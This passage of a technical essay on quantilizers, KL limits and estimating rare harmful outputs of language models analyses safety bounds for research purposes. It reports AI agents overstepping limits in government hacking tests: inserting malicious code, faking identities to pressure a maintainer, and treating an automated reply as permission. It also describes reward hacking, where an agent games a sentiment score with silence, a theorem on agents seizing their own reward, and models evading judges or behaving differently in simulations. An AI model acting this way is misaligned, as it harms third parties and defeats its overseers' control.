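2. The longer program needs $\Delta$ extra bits to recognize $E$, compute the score and search for a good policy, so its initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as large.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of evidence changes the ratio between their weights.
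4. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives the near-optimal policy $\pi^*$ a total weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$.

In symbols, for every sequence of later actions $a$,

$$D(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a).$$

The KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the imitator is then at most $\Delta$ bits, no matter how long the policy runs or how much the trusted people would have disliked it. If near-maximal proxy scores require something catastrophic, such as the agent seizing control of its own reward, a KL limit of $\Delta$ bits permits the catastrophe.

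More training data hardly helps because, although it makes simple unprecedented events rarer, the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, whose developers keep finding new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent with a KL limit can also imitate people until such an event occurs, then use all the KL divergence it is permitted.

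The paper states the theorem for KL divergence and mentions quantilization only as a closely related approach. But the inequality in the proof also bounds the density ratio, so capping that ratio doesn't remove the problem. A quantilizer can return any output the imitator can, though with a different frequency.

Suppose that $\Delta = 20$ and that the imitator gives the harmful policy a probability of exactly $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A KL limit of 10 bits lets an optimizer follow that policy 55% of the time. A quantilizer with the same divergence has $q = 2^{-10}$, makes about 1,000 draws, and follows the policy at most 0.1% of the time. It would need about a million draws to follow the policy every time. Neither method limits divergence from the trusted people, because they would never follow the policy.

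Nobody knows $\Delta$ for a real model. If the search procedure and the score took 1,000 bits to write down, the policy's guaranteed probability would be far too small to matter for a single choice by a 0.01-quantilizer. It could still matter for an agent with a KL penalty. At 0.01 nats per token, the agent's KL divergence from the base distribution can reach about 1,440 bits after 100,000 tokens. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes a new choice at every step could also reach 1,000 bits after about 300 choices.

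Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. In a simulated chat, Mixtral wrote a student's lines and a reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by a separate sentiment model. Over the whole 256-token conversation, the agent could diverge from the same Mixtral model by at most 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence, depending on the run.

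With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the agent could collect this reward many times in one conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only in part. GPT-3.5-turbo, which compared pairs of transcripts, rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget did not make empty replies rarer, and with 20 nats it made them more frequent.

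A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people whose writing the model had learned from. This is decent evidence for the general mechanism, in which an initial step that adds little divergence leads into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. The experiment didn't test the part of the theory about near-optimal policies, and an annoying teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe. It also didn't include a quantilizer. A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats would need about 22,000 draws per conversation, and one with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of only 4.6 nats.

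The paper proposes a *pessimistic* imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of hypotheses that the evidence still supports, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set contains the true hypothesis, which a suitable setting makes very likely, then $D(a) \le T(a)$ for every action. This is the capped ratio from earlier with $M = 1$, so the quantilizer's original bound relative to the trusted people applies again.

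These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. A quantilizer has to count those requests as possible outcomes. If it discarded them and drew again, and nine draws in ten were requests, every remaining action would become ten times as likely. The requests become rarer with experience, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. But no one knows a practical way to run this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models, though they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same hypothesis.

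### Unsanctioned actions by agents

Recent tests of AI agents provide harm rates for the bound. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times on simulated networks in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

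Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, an average across models whose rates differ widely. If that were the base distribution's harm rate, a 0.1-quantilizer over complete runs could take unsanctioned action up to 82% of the time, and the bound would exceed 100% for $q$ below 0.082.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Bound for $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | Above 100% |
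| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 29% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | None seen | Unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 82% |

These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt named several systems as out of scope but didn't explicitly tell the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI also can't say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. The ten runs weren't independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

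The 82% is also a worst case, in which every bad run scores in the top tenth. This could happen on a task with no permitted solution, where every successful run breaks the rules. If the score records whether the agent solved the challenge, a quantilizer would select those runs first. On tasks where rule-breaking runs fail, the quantilizer discards them.

However, discarding a run doesn't undo what the agent did during it. Throwing away a draft answer harms nobody, but an email to a stranger stays sent whether or not the quantilizer selects that run. At a rate of 8.2% per run, ten independent live runs have a 57% chance of including at least one with unsanctioned action. A builder who wants to quantilize over agents therefore has to sample plans, or runs in a sealed simulation, and carry out only the selected one. The simulation must resemble the real world closely enough for the agent to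 behave the same way in both.

AISI's follow-up tests used such simulations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still attacked occasionally. It often asked for permission first, and when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval. AISI says the main limitation of the tests is that a model may behave differently if it notices it is in a simulation.

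A change of setting can reverse the ranking of two models. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* says that in a simulation of ordinary coding work, seriously misaligned behaviour was about half as common in Astra as in Sol. But in AISI's simulation, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack. A builder therefore needs a harm rate for the particular task, tools and instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its own tests that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

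### Sampling where several models agree

A builder who can't sufficiently trust any particular model may still believe that most models in a group are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) shows how to use such a group without knowing which members are safe. The method returns an answer only if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it.

The builder has $k$ models, assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, and chooses a maximum number of rounds $R$. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

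1. It picks one of the $k$ models at random and draws an answer $y$.
2. It computes the probability of $y$ under every model and sorts these probabilities.
3. It accepts $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest, divided by the average of all $k$.

If it accepts nothing in $R$ rounds, it abstains. It almost never accepts an answer that has high probability under one malicious model and very low probability under the others.

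Each round draws $y$ with probability equal to the average of the $k$ models' probabilities for $y$, and the acceptance step reduces this to the average of the $s$ smallest. That can't exceed the average over any $s$ safe models. This gives the risk bound: over $R$ rounds, the probability of returning something from a harmful set is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safe models. This is again a capped ratio, with $M = R$, and it holds even if the remaining models are coordinated to cause harm. They can at most choose among $R$ draws from the safe models or force an abstention.

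The algorithm makes at most $R$ draws, each requiring $k$ probability calculations. If each round accepts its draw with probability $Z$, the algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. $Z$ depends on the safe models' overlap, which is how much probability they place on the same answers. With three models, two of them safe, an overlap of 0.2 makes $Z$ at least 0.1. Keeping abstentions below 1% may then take 44 rounds, which also raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

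A builder can quantilize over the answers this method returns, treating an abstention as the lowest-scoring outcome. With $R = 4$ and $q = 0.1$, the combined risk multiplier relative to the safe models is at most 40. If the builder knows the score threshold, the procedure takes an average of at most 40 draws and, with three models, at most 120 probability calculations.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on image generation, using three sources. One source hid a fictitious credit card number in its images, and the other two were ordinary samples from Janus-Pro-7B, an image-generating model. Picking a source at random would give a one-in-three chance of an image with a hidden number. Consensus sampling returned no such images over 30 prompts, and its abstentions fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of bad images could still be as high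 as 12%. The two safe sources also came from the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the experiment didn't test the method's main difficulty, which is limited overlap between safe sources.

Overlap is hard to achieve in long text. Two harmless models may differ slightly in wording or punctuation at every step, so their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. If $Z$ is one in 10,000, the algorithm needs about 10,000 rounds to answer 63% of the time, and its risk bound is 10,000 times the safe models' average risk. Overlap is much easier to achieve for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other short, tightly specified answers.

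The models also have to fail in different ways. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreak prompts that already work on many models, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models. Models trained on the same internet text may simulate the same untrustworthy authors, in which case their agreement is not evidence of safety.

One of their suggestions for increasing overlap is to steer all the models towards a small, weak model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful. The target could be the small model's answers that pass a check, such as valid proofs of a theorem. Sampling directly from that target is the same as running a quantilizer over the small model with a pass-or-fail score, and takes the usual number of draws.

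## Choosing the quantile from harm rate, success rate and compute

Four numbers determine which values of $q$ are acceptable for a task: how often the base distribution causes harm, how much harm per answer the builder will tolerate, how many draws the builder has the compute for, and how often a single draw solves the task. For some tasks no value of $q$ is acceptable, so a quantilizer can't do the job.

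### Three limits on the quantile

Let $h$ be the probability that one draw is harmful, and let $t$ be the highest probability of harm per answer that the builder tolerates. The probability that a quantilizer's answer is harmful is at most $h/q$, so $q$ has to be at least $h/t$ to keep this bound within $t$. A quantilizer with a known threshold makes $1/q$ draws on average, so if the builder has enough compute for $m$ draws per answer, $q$ also has to be at least $1/m$.

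Usefulness sets an upper limit. Let $s$ be the share of draws that solve the task, and suppose that the score ranks every solution above every failure. A quantilizer then always returns a solution if $q$ is no larger than $s$, and otherwise succeeds with probability $s/q$. For reliable success, the three limits give

$$\max\left(\frac{h}{t},\;\frac{1}{m}\right) \;\le\; q \;\le\; s.$$

Such a $q$ exists only if $1/s \le m$ and $h/s \le t$. The first condition means that the builder can draw enough samples to expect a success. The second means that harmful draws are rare compared with successful ones, and no choice of $q$ can change that ratio. Halting weak drafts early can reduce the compute per draw, but it doesn't lower $h/s$. The rate $h$ has to be the deployed model's, including harm from any errors it makes in imitating trusted people.

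### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose that 5% of draws solve a task and one in a million is harmful. The builder tolerates harm in one answer in 10,000 and can run up to 1,000 draws per answer. Then $q$ must be at least 0.01 to meet the harm limit, at least 0.001 to meet the compute limit and at most 0.05 to meet the usefulness limit, so it can lie between 0.01 and 0.05.

At $q = 0.05$, the quantilizer makes 20 draws on average, and at most one answer in 50,000 is harmful. If some solutions are better than others, a lower $q$ may be worth the extra risk. At $q = 0.01$, the answer comes from the best fifth of the solutions, but it takes 100 draws and the bound on harm reaches the full tolerance. Uncertainty about the success rate is another reason to lower $q$. If only 3% of draws solve the task, lowering $q$ from 0.05 to 0.03 cuts the failure rate from 40% to zero.

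A flawed score can make a low $q$ useless. If 1% of draws are wrong answers that score higher than every correct one, the 0.01-quantilizer always fails. The best choice is then $q = 0.06$, which succeeds 83% of the time.

On a harder task, only one draw in 10,000 succeeds, and the other numbers stay the same. For the quantilizer to be useful, $q$ must now be at most 0.0001, which is below both lower limits.

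| Quantile $q$ | Success rate | Average draws | Bound on harm per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10,000 | 1% |

Ten times as much compute would remove the compute limit, but the bound on harm would still be 100 times the tolerance. Meeting the tolerance at $q = 0.0001$ requires a base harm rate of one in a hundred million. Running the 0.01-quantilizer repeatedly until it produces a solution doesn't help either, because that takes 100 answers on average, and the expected number of harmful answers among them can again reach 0.01.

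The 1% figure is a worst case in which every harmful draw scores in the top 0.01%. If harm were independent of the score, the harm rate would stay at one in a million for every $q$. A builder could justify a smaller $q$ this way, but only with good evidence that harmful shortcuts don't score well.

A better base model helps if it raises the success rate by more than the harm rate. Huang and colleagues show that, when a model learns from grading its own outputs, reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can succeed even if the base model rarely produces good responses. But the builder would have to measure the new model's harm rate from scratch.

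### How repeated use spends the tolerance

A tolerance of one in 10,000 sounds strict for one answer but not for a service that gives millions. Over $T$ answers, the expected number of harmful outputs is at most

$$T\,\frac{h}{q}.$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so this holds even if the outputs aren't independent, provided that $h$ is the right harm rate for the prompts in use. It doesn't cover harm that comes from a combination of outputs.

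In the easy case, a 0.05-quantilizer that gives a million answers may produce up to 20 harmful ones, and a 0.01-quantilizer up to 100. Plain sampling can also produce harmful outputs at this volume. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day with a harm rate of one in a million. Such a model produces one harmful output a day on average, and has a 63% chance of producing at least one on any given day.

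A builder can instead set a limit $H$ on the expected number of harmful outputs over the whole deployment. The tolerance per answer is then $H/T$, and since $q$ can't exceed $s$, the bound allows at most

$$T = \frac{H\,s}{h}$$

solved tasks. With $H = 0.01$, this permits 500 answers to the easy task and one to the hard task. Someone with a single valuable problem might reasonably accept a 1% risk and pay for 10,000 draws. A public service that solved such problems all day could not stay within the same limit.

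### What it costs to verify the harm rate

So far $h$ has been a given number, but somebody has to establish it. The simplest test is to make $N$ draws and see whether any is harmful. If the true rate is $h$, the probability of seeing no harm is $(1-h)^N$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $h$, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5%, and so

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-h)} \approx \frac{3}{h}.$$

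Verifying a harm rate of one in a million takes about 3 million draws with no harmful output. At the earlier price of one cent per draw, the test costs \$30,000, compared with \$1 for the 100 draws a 0.01-quantilizer uses to produce one answer. The hard task needs a harm rate of one in a hundred million, which takes 300 million draws and \$3 million to verify.

A model that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true rate is one in two million, 3 million draws include at least one harmful output 78% of the time. At one in ten million, this happens 26% of the time, so a builder who wants to pass reliably needs a model with a harm rate far below the claimed one.

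A larger $q$ reduces the number of draws the test needs. With the same tolerance of one in 10,000, a 0.05-quantilizer needs a base harm rate of at most one in 200,000, which takes 600,000 draws to verify. The builder could also test the quantilizer's own answers. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful takes 30,000 answers. Generating them at $q = 0.01$ again takes 3 million draws, but people have to inspect only 30,000 outputs instead of 3 million. However, the result applies only to the score used in the test, whereas a test of the base distribution covers any score.

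The comparison is worse for a whole deployment, because keeping the expected number of harmful outputs below $H$ requires a test with $3/H$ times as many draws as the deployment will make. With $H = 0.01$, this is 300 times as many. Testing by plain sampling takes fewer draws than the deployment only if the builder can tolerate an expected total of more than three harmful outputs.

These figures assume that the tester recognizes every harmful output. If a judge catches only half of them, the test needs 6 million draws. If the judge also raises a false alarm on one output in 1,000, someone has to review about 6,000 false alarms in those draws. And if the judge never recognizes some kind of harm, such as a subtle security hole in a program, more draws won't reveal it. Angell and colleagues, who use language models as judges, acknowledge that the judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently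 capable misaligned system could evade them.

Harm rates also differ from prompt to prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to refuse them, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

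Small changes of wording can also change the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had another model rewrite most of these requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective, and for one request to Phi-4 the estimate rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. A test spread over typical prompts can therefore bound total harm on similar prompts, but not the risk on a prompt that an attacker chooses.

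### Estimating a harm rate with fewer draws

Plain sampling wastes nearly all of its draws on harmless outputs. *Importance sampling* draws from a different model that produces harm more often, then corrects for the difference. If $R$ is that other model and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are its outputs, the estimate is

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{D(y_i)}{R(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ is harmful}].$$

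An output that $R$ produces 1,000 times as often as $D$ does gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average if $R$ can produce every harmful output that $D$ can.

Angell and colleagues build $R$ by steering the original model. They average the difference between its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add that average to its activations while it writes. To keep $R$ close to the original model, they mix the two models' token probabilities and can switch back to the original after some number of tokens. They report that this matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and that 500 draws are enough for a harm rate of around one in 10,000.

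That is a large reduction, but the comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. The reference estimates used 10,000 plain draws per request. At a true rate of one in 10,000, that many draws contain no harmful output 37% of the time, and the researchers excluded requests whose reference estimate was zero. Estimates far below one in 10,000, such as the one for Phi-4, have no direct check. The method also requires the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single-turn conversations with models that don't write out their reasoning before answering.

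The estimate can also be far too low if the steered model rarely produces some kind of harm. Suppose that steering makes insults 1,000 times as common but leaves dangerous instructions as rare as before. A test with 500 draws would almost certainly miss the instructions, so the estimate would cover only insults. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) found a mild version of this problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They set up two methods of this type to find highly toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate the rate of a broader class that included less toxic ones. Both estimates were only about 40% of the true rate.

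Liu and colleagues propose a method that draws every token from the original model. It works as follows:

1. Start many partial answers, each with an equal share of the total probability as its weight.
2. At regular checkpoints, group the partial answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, based on the model's internal activations early on and on the harm score later.
3. Copy partial answers in sparsely filled groups and drop some in crowded ones, dividing each group's total weight equally among those that remain.
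4. When the answers are complete, add up the weights of the harmful ones.

The estimate is right on average no matter how the groups are chosen, but poor groups make it noisier. In a test with a small story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories was about one in 80,000. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by harm score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was even less efficient. Even with the best grouping, the typical error of one run of 14,336 samples was larger than the true rate. Doubling efficiency would cut the earlier test from 3 million draws to perhaps 1.5 million.

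Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For requests about illegal goods, the reference harm rate was 0.25%. The importance-sampling estimates averaged 0.57%, and the estimates from Liu and colleagues' own method averaged 0.31%. Each average covers only five runs, and Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the results suggest that the claimed savings vary by prompt.

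For still rarer events, it matters whether an estimate is too high or too low. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the probability that a random input makes one particular token the model's top choice. They used transformers with one to four layers and probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no such input and returned zero. Another method, which splits each internal activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

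Their own method reaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them and repeats, then multiplies the fractions that passed each stage. It was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the recombination method did better when underestimates counted more. Underestimates are more dangerous for a quantilizer because if the true harm rate is ten times the estimate, the true bound on harm is also ten times the estimated bound. An overestimate only makes the builder choose a larger $q$ than necessary or give up on the task.

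### Predicting harm on new prompts

A builder can test only a small share of the prompts that a service will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a test set to the most dangerous ones in a much larger deployment. For each prompt they measure the probability $p$ of a harmful output and convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores

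$$\ln(\text{share of prompts that score above } \psi) \approx a\,\psi + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To predict the worst score among 90,000 prompts, for example, they use the line to find the score that only one prompt in 90,000 should exceed.

The forecasting method was tested on Claude models with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, because this can be computed without sampling. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of sizes, 72% were, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the misses must often have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

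They also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is harmful,

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability for prompt $i$. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for a forecast that extrapolates this far, but it isn't enough to choose $q$ in the easy case, where the acceptable range, from 0.01 to 0.05, spans only a factor of five. If the true harm rate were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the harm limit would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, above the maximum of 0.05, and no value of $q$ would be acceptable. The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and attackers have an incentive to make them differ.

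Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate how many draws a prompt takes to produce its first unsafe output. They train a second model to predict a lower bound on this number from the prompt, then use separate prompts to adjust the bound until it holds about 90% of the time. To save draws, they sample only some of these separate prompts, up to the predicted bound, and reweight the results to account for the skipped ones. After that, computing a bound for a new prompt takes one run of the second model and no draws from the language model.

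The experiment used nearly 100,000 sentence openings and about 30 million responses from the 1-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 1B, and it treated an automatic toxicity classifier's labels as the truth. The method stayed close to its 90% target at every budget tested. The guarantee doesn't require successive responses to be independent, so it can cover users who keep revising a request. But it is an average over prompts, so a builder can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% still applies to them.

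This could help a service spot risky prompts or limit repeated attempts, but it doesn't establish a tolerance of one in 10,000. If the predicted bound exceeds 100 draws, a 0.01-quantilizer limited to 100 draws has about a 90% chance of drawing no unsafe response, which leaves up to a 10% chance of drawing one. Raising the target to 99.99% wouldn't be enough. With about 20,000 calibration prompts, as in the experiment, a guarantee that holds in 95% of calibrations still lets the real figure fall at least three percentage points below the target. Reducing that margin to 0.01 percentage points would take about 2 billion prompts.

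### Estimating harm without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to calculate such probabilities from a network's structure. Wu and Hilton (2024) worked on this problem at ARC, using small transformers, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Parulekar and Liu later used the same setting.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of a network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare risk. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$ draws to produce one catastrophe on average, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. The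 resulting estimate is rough, because a million draws contain each condition only about once on average. The saving also depends on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million.

ARC's general conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does with the same computation. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples. ARC expects such an algorithm to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. But the harm estimate would still depend on a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

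The strongest results so far are for simple networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes an algorithm that carries averages, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew for rarer events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that sampling is essentially useless for estimating probabilities far below one divided by the number of samples.

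Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters. Language models that a builder might want to quantilize have billions of parameters.
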